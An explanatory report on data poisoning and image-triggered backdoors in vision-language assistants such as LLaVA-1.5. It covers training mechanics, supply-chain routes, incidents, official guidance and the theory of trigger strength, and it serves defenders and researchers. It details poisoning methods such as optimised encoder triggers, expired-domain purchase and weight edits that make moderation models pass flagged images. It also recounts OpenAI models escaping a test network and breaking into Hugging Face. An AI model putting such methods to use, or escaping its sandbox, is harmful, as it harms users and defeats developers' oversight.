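# Image-triggered backdoors and stealthy data poisoning in vision-language assistants

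## What does it mean to poison a vision-language assistant?

A vision-language assistant, or vision-language model, is a program that takes an image and some text, usually a question or request, and answers in text. People use these programs to caption photographs, moderate content, interpret medical scans and describe traffic scenes. Developers train the model on many images paired with the answers they want, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until its answers resemble those. An attacker poisons the assistant by adding examples to the training data or altering the weights directly, which gives it a behaviour that its developer did not choose and may never discover in testing. The idea comes from image classification, where Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier that labelled stop signs as speed limit signs when they had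 a special sticker on them.

### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose someone photographs a burger and fries and asks whether this is a healthy lunch. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model on which researchers have since tested many attacks. The photograph passes through the model's three parts in order.

LLaVA-1.5 first passes an image through its vision encoder, CLIP, which was already trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP takes the image at 336 by 336 pixels, cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide, and turns each square into a vector, or list of numbers. This produces 24 rows of 24 image tokens. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the same total, 576, for one view of this size. Each token holds 1,024 numbers, but the language backbone, a text model named Vicuna, works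 with vectors of 4,096 numbers in its 7-billion-parameter version (*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, 2026). A small two-layer network, the projector, therefore converts the tokens to the larger size. The backbone receives the 576 converted tokens alongside the tokens of the question and writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each based on the image, the question and the answer so far.

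The backbone receives the encoder's summary of an image, not the pixels. According to *From Pixels to Words* (2026), encoders like CLIP keep the high-level meaning of a picture and discard much of its texture and fine spatial structure. Two photographs that look quite different to a person can therefore produce similar tokens, which is very useful to an attacker.

The same three-part design spread from LLaVA to the InternVL and Qwen-VL families. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) kept it for Qwen3-VL but also fed features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Some newer models drop the encoder and pass raw image patches to the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, predict that these models will catch up with encoder-based ones at around 10^22 training operations, roughly a thousandth of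 what a recent flagship model uses. Published poisoning attacks mostly target models with a separate encoder, and some exploit that separation, so they may not work unchanged on models without one.

### How fine-tuning turns examples into behaviour

Once the parts are connected, visual instruction tuning turns them into an assistant by training them further on triples of an image, an instruction and the desired answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this step with the first LLaVA, using 158,000 examples. GPT-4 wrote the answers from captions and object positions, without seeing the images. LLaVA-1.5 used 665,000 examples, all from public data.

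For an image *I*, an instruction *x* and a desired answer *y* of *T* tokens, training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the answer:

$$-\log p(y \mid x, I) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I)$$

Each term in the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the next correct token, given everything before it. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. The optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset. In LLaVA, only the answer tokens and the end-of-answer marker count towards the loss. The image and the question affect the prediction, but the model is not penalised for failing to reproduce them.

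The formula has no term for truth. Training raises the probability of whatever the dataset gives as the desired answer to the burger question, whether that is "No, it is high in salt and fat" or an attacker's "Yes, it is rich in vitamins". Data poisoning therefore needs no bug in the training software.

Developers rarely update every weight at once. They freeze some parts of the model, holding those weights constant while the others change. Liu and colleagues trained the first LLaVA in two stages, keeping the vision encoder frozen throughout. They trained only the projector in the first stage, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and the projector and backbone together in the second. A frozen encoder turns a given photograph into the same tokens before and after fine-tuning, so poisoned fine-tuning data can only change weights in other parts of the model. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A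 Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, criticise freezing the encoder because it leaves that part without any safety training. Not all developers keep it frozen. The Qwen team froze the encoder and backbone only for an initial alignment stage, then trained all parts together on trillions of tokens.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a variant that needs less compute because it freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. In *LoRA* (2021), this cut the number of trainable parameters for the language model GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000.

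### Three ways to get the wrong answer about a burger

An attacker who wants the assistant to call the burger healthy has three quite different options.

One way to poison a vision-language assistant is to plant a backdoor. For example, the attacker adds training examples in which a small coloured patch sits in the corner of a picture of food and the answer praises the food. After fine-tuning, the assistant calls a burger nutritious when the patch is there, but still calls it unhealthy otherwise. The patch is the trigger and the false praise is the payload, which could also be a refusal, an advertisement or a dangerous instruction. The attack works only if somebody gets the trigger into the picture when the assistant is in use. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute (2025), backdoors are the only attacks that require control of both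 the training data and the data at the time of use.

Triggerless poisoning needs no patch. The assistant calls burgers healthy in anyone's photograph, and nobody has to alter the user's picture. Similarly, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, poisoned LLaVA-1.5 so that it described junk food as healthy and nutritious. They argue that such attacks have a wider reach than jailbreaks (inputs designed to get a model past its safety rules) because poisoning affects people who ask innocent questions. However, a developer who happens to test the model on burgers will see the problem, whereas a backdoored model can pass the same test.

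The third option leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker alters the pixels of one photograph of a burger, often invisibly, until an unpoisoned assistant misreads it. This is a test-time adversarial image, which NIST classifies as evasion, an attack that happens after deployment. Gu and colleagues compared such inputs to "bugs in non-malicious models". Retraining on cleaner data would not fix this, because the training data were already clean.

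The line between the first two is not always clear. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that runs a dozen attacks under common conditions, includes Shadowcast among the backdoors, which is defensible if the burger itself counts as the trigger. But a burger photograph has no trigger-free version for comparison, and the benchmark reports no figure for Shadowcast's success without the trigger. The practical difference is whether an ordinary, unaltered photograph sets off the payload.

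### What the attacker controls

Suppose an attacker wants the assistant to call all burgers healthy and can only add image-text pairs to the training set. The crude approach is to pair photographs of burgers with text about vitamins. These are dirty-label pairs, in which the text doesn't match the image, and anyone who looks at them can tell.

A clean-label pair looks correct to a human reviewer because its text accurately describes the visible image. Xu and colleagues start with a photograph of healthy food and a text that accurately describes it as healthy. They then change the pixels by an amount too small to see, so that the vision encoder's output for this picture moves close to its output for junk food. The backbone receives something like a burger's tokens together with praise for the nutrients, and training teaches it to associate the two. Xu and colleagues consider this the more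 realistic threat for visual instruction tuning, because fine-tuning datasets tend to be of much higher quality than uncurated pretraining data.

Researchers disagree about what counts as clean-label poisoning. NIST uses the term for attacks in which the attacker does not control the labels. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule strictly to assistants, so the attacker may change only the image and must leave the text exactly as it was in the clean dataset. Shadowcast does not meet that standard because its attacker also writes the text. The disagreement arises because the term comes from image classification, where a label is a class name and keeping it correct means keeping it unchanged. A photograph of a salad, however, has many correct descriptions, and the attacker gains by picking one that dwells on nutrition. From here on, this report calls a poisoned pair clean-label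 if a person would accept the image and text as correctly matched, because that determines whether a human reviewer catches it. A clean-label attack may or may not use a trigger. CBV does, and its success rate exceeded 80%.

Attackers also differ in how much control they have over training. A data-level attacker can add or alter training examples but cannot change how training runs. Guo and colleagues, for example, consider one who publishes a poisoned dataset and waits for someone to download it. A training-level attacker runs the fine-tuning, or otherwise has the weights, and hands over a finished model. BackdoorVLM's training objective is the loss on clean examples plus λ times the loss on poisoned examples. For a data-level attacker, the two losses are the same function and λ is 1, because the developer's software treats all examples alike. A training-level attacker can choose λ or write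 a different loss, such as one that penalises any drift on clean inputs.

An attacker who controls training does not always do better than one who only poisons the data. BackdoorVLM tested LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA applied to all parts of the model, a patch trigger and a poison rate of 5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the poisoned data made the model refuse to answer on 100.0% of triggered inputs. BadToken, a training-level method with specially designed losses, reached 99.9% and did more damage to ordinary question answering (a score of 65.6, against 72.4 for ordinary fine-tuning). BackdoorVLM kept BadToken's original loss weights, though, and a determined attacker would presumably retune them.

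Attacks differ in what the attacker knows as well as in what the attacker can change. The basic form of Shadowcast needs a copy of the target's vision encoder, which is not hard to get when so many assistants share a public one. Xu and colleagues also tested a version in which the attacker prepares the poison on a different model.

### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears, and it means little unless compared with the same rate when the trigger is absent. BackdoorVLM, for example, tests backdoors meant to make LLaVA-1.5 comply with harmful requests. A small patch used as the trigger, at a poison rate of about 1%, had almost no effect. The poisoned model complied 32.3% of the time with the patch and 26.1% without it, while the original model complied 35.6% of the time. When the trigger was instead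 a picture blended faintly over the whole image, the poisoned model complied 95.4% of the time with the trigger and 0.0% without it. This second model looks safer than the original to anyone who does not know the trigger, partly because its training set also paired harmful requests without the trigger with refusals.

Success rates for different payloads are not directly comparable because the tests differ. BackdoorVLM counts a refusal only if it matches a fixed sentence exactly, but counts a concept swap if the word "banana" appears where "car" belongs. Triggerless poisoning needs a different control, and the natural one is an unpoisoned model tested on the same photographs.

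The poison rate is the number of poisoned examples as a share of the training set. With 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, it is 200 / 20,200, or about 1%. BackdoorVLM counts only examples that carry both the trigger and the payload as poisoned, and leaves out the untriggered refusals just mentioned, so an attacker with a reported poison rate of 1% may have written noticeably more than 1% of the data.

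An attacker also wants the model to stay good at its job, since a broken assistant invites inspection. Two scores track this. CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, proposed for captions, measures agreement with descriptions that people wrote of the same image. For a caption *c* and *m* human captions *s*, the formula as it appears in *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) amounts to

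$$\mathrm{CIDEr}(c, S) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\big(g^n(c),\, g^n(s_j)\big)$$

Here *gⁿ* is a vector of weights for the *n*-word phrases in a caption, with little weight on phrases that occur in descriptions of many images. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when the captions share no phrases. Published scores are scaled up, so values above 100 are normal. The VQA score similarly grades short answers to questions about images. An answer earns full credit if at least three of the ten people who answered the same question gave it, and partial credit if one or two did.

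CIDEr in particular is easy to misread. LLaVA-1.5 scored 106.1 in BackdoorVLM before fine-tuning and about 126 after fine-tuning on data that included poison. Qwen2.5-VL went from 37.6 to about 138. The scores rose because the fine-tuning data contained captions in the style of the test set, which CIDEr rewards, not because the poison improved the models' vision. VQA scores fell slightly after the same fine-tuning, from 76.7 to about 75.2 for LLaVA-1.5, and BackdoorVLM interprets this as minor damage from the attack. But its "clean" baseline is the model before any fine-tuning, so the drop mixes the effect of the poison with the effect of 20,000 harmless examples. A model fine-tuned on the harmless examples alone would separate the two.

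## How could poisoned data or a poisoned model reach a developer?

A developer who builds an assistant like LLaVA-1.5 relies on strangers, including the people who compiled the training set, the owners of the websites that host its images, and the laboratory that released the vision encoder. An attacker could be one of these strangers, or could break into their systems and alter what they supply. How much the attacker controls depends on the route.

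At one extreme, the attacker controls a few training examples. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues study services in which a vendor fine-tunes its own assistant on data that a customer uploads, then returns the customised model. The attacker mixes pictures containing a trigger into an otherwise legitimate upload and pairs each with a fixed reply such as "I can't answer this question". The vendor's ordinary fine-tuning then trains the model to give that reply when the trigger appears.

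At the other extreme, the attacker supplies a finished model. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) directly changed the weights of open models that screen images for harmful content, without poisoning any training data. With a faint trigger added, the altered models passed as safe 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. The BadVision attack falls between these extremes because it poisons only the vision encoder.

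| Route | What the attacker controls | What the developer can check | Published attacks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public instruction-tuning set | Image, question and answer of some examples | Whether the copy matches the original; a sample of pairs, by eye | Shadowcast, CBV, the patch attacks in BackdoorVLM |
| Images and captions from the web | The image; the caption too, if the attacker owns the page at the time of the crawl | Whether the image has changed since someone listed it | CBV |
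| Outside labelling firm | The answers, usually not the images | Agreement between independent labellers | Backdoors triggered by objects already in the pictures |
| Customer upload to a fine-tuning service | The whole upload | The upload itself, and the model's behaviour in use | Rong and colleagues |
| Downloaded checkpoint or adapter | Every weight in the file | Frozen parts, against their original release | BadToken, Dabholkar and colleagues |
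| Shared vision encoder | Every weight in the encoder | The encoder, against its original release | BadVision |

### Public training sets

All 665,000 of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning examples came from public data. An attacker can reach developers who use such data by publishing a useful but poisoned dataset, or by re-uploading a popular one with some examples changed. The changed copy is easier to catch, because a developer can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the one the original publisher gave. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's cyber security agency and agencies in seven other countries, recommends this check but warns that it verifies data only against its source. The hashes will still match if the publisher poisoned the data before releasing it.

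Poisoning 1% of LLaVA-1.5's full training mixture would take about 6,700 examples. That is a lot for a casual contributor to slip in, but not for someone who publishes one of the larger datasets in the mixture. For a clinic that fine-tunes on 5,000 scans, 1% is only 50 scans, so small, specialised fine-tuning jobs look like the easier target.

The number of poisoned documents may also matter more than their percentage of the training data. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviews experiments by Souly and colleagues on text models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor across that range, though they were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The backdoor made the models output gibberish, so training a model to give a false diagnosis on a triggered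 X-ray may take more poisoned examples.

### Pictures and captions from the web

Web data reaches a vision-language assistant mostly through the components it is built from. CLIP was trained on pictures and captions gathered online, and the first LLaVA's projector was also first trained on image-caption pairs. Large datasets of this kind, such as LAION-2B and COYO-700M, are lists of web addresses and captions, so each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a domain on the list expires, whoever buys it can choose which pictures later developers download from it. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI and several foreign partners, says that enough domains for an effective attack often cost roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M.

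A domain buyer controls the picture but not the caption, which stays in the dataset's list. CBV works under the same restriction. To spread Shadowcast's claims about junk food, the buyer would have to find domains whose captions already praise a healthy lunch.

The defence takes little effort. The person who compiles the list records a hash of every picture, and developers discard any download whose hash doesn't match. This doesn't catch pictures that were already malicious when they were listed.

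A fresh crawl of the web is harder to defend, because there is no earlier version to compare with and an attacker who owns a page controls both the picture and the text beside it. For this case, NSA suggests that developers could trust an image-caption pair only when it appears on many websites. This may not stop Shadowcast if the developer matches pictures by appearance, because its poisoned images look like ordinary photographs and the developer could mistake one for another copy of a popular picture. Matching exact files would catch it, but would also discard many legitimate pictures that some site had resized.

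Attackers can also poison the language backbone. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026) ("Are bigger AI models easier to poison?"), describes a study by researchers at Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic, who poisoned 0.1% of the text on which they pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters. The largest model wrote the attacker's command in 92.7% of triggered tests, where a test counted as a success if any of 32 attempts contained the command. These models handled only text, but an assistant built on one would start with the backdoor, and inspecting the image data would not reveal it.

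### Labelling firms and fine-tuning customers

Staff at a labelling firm write answers about pictures but usually cannot edit the pictures to add a coloured patch. They could still use something already in the pictures, for instance by writing a false answer whenever a particular logo is visible. The developer's best check is probably to send some of the same pictures to a second, unrelated firm and compare the answers. NSA also advises that whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision cryptographically, which would let a developer trace a bad answer to its author. The labeller may also be a model, as GPT-4 was for the first LLaVA.

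Rong and colleagues treat the customer who uploads data as the attacker and the vendor as the defender. But the vendor returns the backdoored model to the customer who wanted it, so the attack matters only if it harms someone else, such as the people who use the customer's product. I think this threat model gives too little weight to another case, in which an honest customer uploads data that somebody else poisoned. Rong and colleagues give the example of a medical startup that uploads radiology images and reports. If the startup had gathered these from outside sources and some were poisoned, it would be the victim, and the vendor might be the only party with the skill to notice.

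The attack is otherwise realistic, because the uploader controls only the data while the vendor chooses the loss and decides which weights to train.

### Downloaded models

Many developers skip most of the training and download a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, from a public site such as Hugging Face. Others download an adapter, a small file of LoRA matrices to load on top of a public model. An attacker who publishes either kind of file controls all the weights in it.

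Dabholkar and colleagues describe how an attacker could download a reputable image-moderation model, edit it, and publish the result, perhaps under a name that a hurried user would mistake for the original. If a moderation service adopts the edited model, the attacker can post forbidden images that carry the trigger. The attacker doesn't need access to the service's text prompt, because the trigger is in the image. The editing cost under $30 in AI fees per model, changed as few as 0.0003% of the weights, and barely affected the models' scores on ordinary images. An insider could make the same edit on a company's own server.

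A trusted model's reputation does not extend to copies of it. Matsuoka points out that people constantly fine-tune, merge, compress and repackage public models, and that each step is a chance to insert something malicious. Official releases can also be compromised. In July 2025, by his account, an attacker used a poorly restricted access token to put a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension, but a syntax error stopped it from running. Checking the release against Amazon's own hash would not have revealed the tampering, because the altered version was the official one.

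A developer can check a vision-language assistant more thoroughly than a file hash allows, because some of its parts were released earlier and can be compared with the originals. LLaVA-1.5's training kept its CLIP encoder frozen, so every encoder weight in a copy of LLaVA-1.5 should equal the corresponding weight in the original CLIP release, apart from rounding if the copy is stored at lower precision. Any other difference needs an explanation. Freezing makes the encoder the easiest part to verify, but the check shows only that nobody altered it after its release. If the release itself was poisoned, every assistant that reuses it inherits the problem.

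The projector has no earlier version to compare it with, because its makers train it from scratch for each assistant. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 it has about 21 million weights, few enough that a suspicious developer could replace it with one trained on trusted image-caption pairs. The backbone would remain, and it is harder to judge. Fine-tuning changes its weights whether or not the data contain poison, so a difference from the public original doesn't prove poisoning by itself. A developer who receives the fine-tuning as an adapter is a little better off, since they can get the base model from its original publisher and only have to distrust the small adapter file.

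The difference between a poisoned model's weights and the original's may still contain clues. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that an auditor with a trusted copy of the base model can often recover part of a secret trigger phrase from a suspect text model's weights without running it. The method picks the trigger word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Image triggers don't come from such a list, so it is not obvious how to extend the method to them.

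### Which attacker does a paper assume?

Papers about "poisoning" often assume that the attacker controls much more than the training data. Dabholkar and colleagues write that existing backdoor attacks on vision-language models mostly either poison training data or manipulate the fine-tuning pipeline. An attacker who manipulates the pipeline is a malicious supplier. BadToken is an example because it uses custom training losses, which a dataset can't include. A developer who trained on BadToken's poisoned examples in the normal way would be exposed to a different attack.

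The extra control an attack assumes can be less visible than a custom loss. BackdoorVLM's ordinary fine-tuning attacks need only poisoned data in principle, but the benchmark fixes the number of clean examples and which parts of the model are trained. Someone who publishes a poisoned dataset doesn't know how much clean data a developer will add or which parts the developer will freeze. Matsuoka makes a similar point about BadAgent, an attack on text-based agents. BadAgent used no more than 500 malicious examples, but in the main experiments they made up half of the fine-tuning data.

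A model supplier can do anything a data poisoner can, so an attack that works through data alone is evidence for both threats, while one that needs control of training is evidence only about suppliers. The defences also differ, because a developer who suspects the data can remove examples and retrain, but one who has only a finished model has no examples to inspect.

### Has it happened?

Nobody has publicly confirmed an image-triggered backdoor in a deployed assistant. The closest thing to a systematic check is Matsuoka's review of threats to language-model agents, which covered evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model. He did not search specifically for image triggers, and he presents the finding as a limit of the evidence he reviewed, not as proof that no such backdoor exists.

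The malicious models found on public hubs are ordinary malware. Matsuoka cites the security company JFrog, which reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. Such an attack is possible because Pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, can run code when someone opens the file. PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository* reports that in May 2026 researchers found a Hugging Face repository that impersonated an OpenAI project and spread information-stealing software. The Next Web (2026) concluded that month that none of the hubs' security measures had prevented such attacks.

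Configuration files are another route. TechRepublic's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* describes a flaw in how Transformers, a widely used library for running models, processed them. People had downloaded vulnerable versions about 232 million times before a fix came out, though the flaw affected only those who had also installed an optional package. The article describes a vulnerability rather than an actual attack.

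Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from a malicious rule learned in its weights, and the two need different defences. Developers can avoid Pickle by using SafeTensors, a format that stores weights without executable code. But SafeTensors does nothing about malicious behaviour in the model itself, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes. A backdoored moderation model would load from a SafeTensors file without any warning.

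Evidence of tampered datasets is weaker. NCSC-NZ, citing joint reporting on AI data security, states that attackers are already poisoning AI training data. It adds that 2025 research found several organisations had been victims, but it names no case. The joint reporting is probably the NSA-led guidance, which discusses how cheaply someone could poison web datasets and draws on investigations from 2023. That guidance is better evidence that the attack is practical than that it is happening.

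The closest call came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test network and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to test the models' hacking ability. In Matsuoka's account, the models uploaded malicious dataset configurations and gained the ability to run code on one of the site's data-processing systems. Investigators found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset, but the intrusion showed that someone who breaks into a hub could be in a position to try to do so.

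Demonstrations of such attacks are plentiful and getting cheaper. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that a security researcher poisoned an open model in about an hour for under $100. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

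It is hard to know how reassuring the lack of confirmed cases is. Backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft observes, so a successful attack might go unnoticed. But Matsuoka argues that ordinary malware is easier to make reliable, and a thief who wants passwords has little reason to use image triggers. They are better suited to evading moderation, because there the attacker already chooses the picture.

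### What governments advise

Official guidance covers the routes fairly well but is weaker on backdoors. NCSC-NZ tells organisations to ask suppliers where their training data came from and how they know that nobody has modified the model, to quarantine and test outside data before using it, and to keep a register of approved model versions. It also recommends regular performance tests, which would catch a model that has become worse at its job, but a backdoored model can still score well.

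The NSA advises developers to consider requiring formal certification that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. For a downloaded projector, such certification may be the only assurance available, but it doesn't cover poisoning that no one has discovered. Proving who released a model would be a first step. Hugging Face has introduced model signing, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that few people use it and that there is no standard way to verify a model's integrity across platforms.

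Some of the advice may already be out of date. NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them, as long as there are few of them. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest otherwise for text models, where roughly 250 poisoned documents worked regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. NSA calls filtering poison out of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and says it cannot yet prescribe precise methods.

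## How does training teach the model to react to an image trigger?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes on *N* clean examples and *M* poisoned ones, with the same loss for all of them. In a poisoned example, the image *Ĩ* contains the trigger and the answer *ỹ* contains the payload. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$\frac{1}{N+M}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, I_i) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{M} -\log p(\tilde{y}_j \mid x_j, \tilde{I}_j)\right]$$

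The clean sum falls when the model gives ordinary answers to ordinary images, and the poisoned sum falls when it gives the payload in response to triggered ones. The developer sees only the total of the two. At a poison rate of 1%, the poisoned sum has one term for every 99 in the clean sum, yet it can still control some of the model's behavior.

### How one example in a hundred can win

The clean examples contain no trigger, so their loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to one. A model can therefore have a low loss on both the clean and poisoned examples by giving the payload on triggered images and ordinary answers on all others. Since reducing one loss barely interferes with reducing the other, the summed loss on the poisoned examples doesn't have to outweigh the sum on the clean ones.

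Poisoned examples also start with a much higher loss than clean ones. Suppose every answer is one token long, and before fine-tuning the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 on clean examples and gives the payload 0.0001 on triggered ones. Out of 100 examples, the 99 clean ones add about 22 to the loss and the poisoned one adds about 9, so 1% of the data accounts for 29% of the loss. Training on an example pushes up the score of its target token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. This is nearly 1 for the poisoned example and 0.2 for a clean one. Clean examples also push the weights in many directions, since each photograph needs its own answer, while poisoned examples all push the same way. Once the model has learned the payload, *p* approaches 1 and the push weakens, so the poisoned examples stop disturbing the rest of the model.

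This assumes that the model can tell triggered images from clean ones. If the trigger made no difference to what the trainable parts received, the model would have to give the payload the same probability *q* on every image. With a poison rate of π, its loss would be −(1 − π) log(1 − *q*) − π log *q*, which is smallest when *q* = π. A model trained on 1% poison would therefore give the payload 1% probability with or without the trigger, and would almost always write something else.

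When the model can tell triggered images from clean ones, its behaviour on clean images hardly changes. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) works this out exactly for a very small classifier that separates two bell-shaped clusters of data. The change in clean accuracy is proportional to π², where π is the poison rate. At low poison rates, the poison makes one class slightly easier to classify and the other slightly harder, and the two effects nearly cancel.

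### The frozen-encoder obstacle

Many developers keep the vision encoder frozen, which makes the trigger harder for the model to detect. A small patch may barely change the encoder's output, and training cannot make the encoder more sensitive to it. *VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang et al., 2024) identified this problem in OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model in which fine-tuning changes only the layers connecting a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen language model. With ordinary triggers, the features of clean and triggered images overlapped almost completely, even though the model was being trained to produce an ordinary caption for clean images and the payload for triggered ones. When Liang and colleagues trained the encoder as well, the features of the triggered images formed a separate cluster.

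Because the encoder cannot adapt to the trigger, Liang and colleagues optimised a visual pattern to suit the encoder, using two objectives. The first pushes the features of a triggered image away from those of the same image without the trigger, and away from CLIP's features for the correct caption. The second pulls the features of different triggered images towards each other. The triggered images therefore already form a cluster before fine-tuning, which only has to teach the model to associate that cluster with the payload. The attacker needs a copy of the encoder, but no access to the rest of the model or to the training process.

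They tested this on image captioning, where the trigger was meant to make the model answer about a banana. They poisoned 116 examples, or 0.5% of a set of image descriptions, and fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo. When they added the trigger to photographs from COCO, a standard captioning dataset, 99.82% of the captions mentioned a banana. With an ordinary patch and the same number of poisoned examples, 37.30% did. The CIDEr score on clean photographs was 87.19, compared with 87.17 for a model fine-tuned without poison.

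The 99.82% comes from a version that also put a trigger phrase in the question, but the image trigger did just as well alone, at 99.94%. Further tests support the explanation about overlapping features. With half as much poison, the ordinary patch succeeded 0.66% of the time. A trigger optimised only to cluster the features reached 16.64%, since a tight cluster helps little if it sits among the clean images. One optimised only to separate the features reached 88.96%, and one optimised for both reached 96.68%.

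The method depends heavily on using the right encoder to make the image trigger. Triggers made for CLIP encoders of two other sizes succeeded about 1% of the time, though one made for a CLIP encoder with a different architecture succeeded 64.62% of the time.

The size of the advantage over ordinary triggers is less certain. The 2024 preprint reports 62.52 percentage points, but the journal version, by Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), reports 15.68. *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that ordinary patches still work with a frozen encoder, but less efficiently. In its attack on BLIP-2, whose encoder and language model were also frozen, a plain patch succeeded on 98% to 100% of captions. More poison probably explains part of the difference, since the lowest poisoning rate the paper discusses is 5%, ten times the rate in Liang's main test. With enough poisoned examples, the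 trainable layers can apparently learn to pick up a faint signal.

### A toy case: why faint triggers are harder

A simple example, an illustration rather than a model of any real assistant, shows what "faint" costs. Suppose all clean images produce the same feature vector, which we can set to zero, and the trigger shifts it by a vector *d*. A linear readout multiplies the features by a weight vector *w* to get a score. It must score 0 on clean images and 1 on triggered ones, so

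$$w \cdot d = 1, \qquad \text{which requires} \qquad |w| \ge \frac{1}{|d|}$$

The smallest weight vector that works points in the same direction as *d* and has length 1/|*d*|. That length is 2 for a shift of 0.5 and 20 for a shift of 0.05.

Large weights are a problem because they take longer to learn. If *w* starts at zero and training minimises the squared error, each step changes *w* by an amount proportional to |*d*|, and the score changes by |*d*| times the change in *w*. The score therefore approaches 1 at a speed proportional to π|*d*|², where π is the poison rate. A trigger ten times fainter needs 100 times as many steps, or 100 times as much poison for the same number of steps.

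Large weights also amplify the differences between photographs. If clean images vary along *d* with a standard deviation of 0.1, a weight of 2 gives their scores a standard deviation of about 0.2, and a threshold of 0.5 separates most of them from triggered images. A weight of 20 raises the standard deviation to 2, so many ordinary photographs would exceed that threshold and set off the payload.

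A trigger therefore works best if it changes the image in a way that natural images rarely vary. Theoretical work on simpler models supports this. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) finds that the best direction for a trigger of a given size is the one along which the density of clean data falls fastest. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear classifiers. Seddik and Seddik's formula is consistent with both papers, because it divides by how much the data vary along the trigger's direction. Their text contradicts the formula, since it describes a trigger as more efficient along a direction in which the data vary a lot.

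A trigger's effect depends on how much it shifts the encoder's features, not how much it changes the pixels. A patch 20 pixels wide in the corner of a 336-pixel image overlaps only four of the 576 squares that LLaVA-1.5's encoder reads. Lyu and colleagues found that patches of 5 and 10 pixels worked less often than patches of 20. A fainter trigger can work almost as well, however, if its pattern suits the encoder. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) compares triggers that change each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels with triggers limited to 8. It scores them by how well the similarity between a caption and the attacker's target separates a backdoored model's output from a clean model's, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The stronger trigger scored 0.984 and the fainter one 0.946.

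### Can better learners be fooled more cheaply?

The toy readout has fixed features, whereas a neural network can learn new ones, and Seddik and Seddik compared the two cases. With fixed features, the attack's success depends on the poison rate times the square of the trigger strength, as in the toy case. An attacker who uses 100 times less poison therefore needs a trigger ten times stronger. When the classifier can learn a feature that responds to the trigger, success depends on the poison rate times the fourth power of the strength, so the same reduction in poison requires a trigger only about 3.2 times stronger. On simulated data with the statistics of handwritten 3s and 8s, poisoning 1% of one class made the attack succeed 97% of the time against the feature-learning classifier and 15% of the time against the linear one.

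An assistant with a frozen encoder probably falls in between. Its projector and backbone can learn to detect a trigger, but only from the encoder's output.

Seddik and Seddik suggest that their result helps to explain why roughly 250 documents were enough to poison text models of very different sizes. The explanation is only partial, because under their formula the trigger must be about 2.1 times stronger if the clean data grow twentyfold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same. Souly and colleagues' attack did not need a stronger trigger.

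*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can backdoor a linear model if its trigger is strong enough. The required strength grows with the number of clean examples, but an image trigger's strength is limited because pixels have a maximum brightness.

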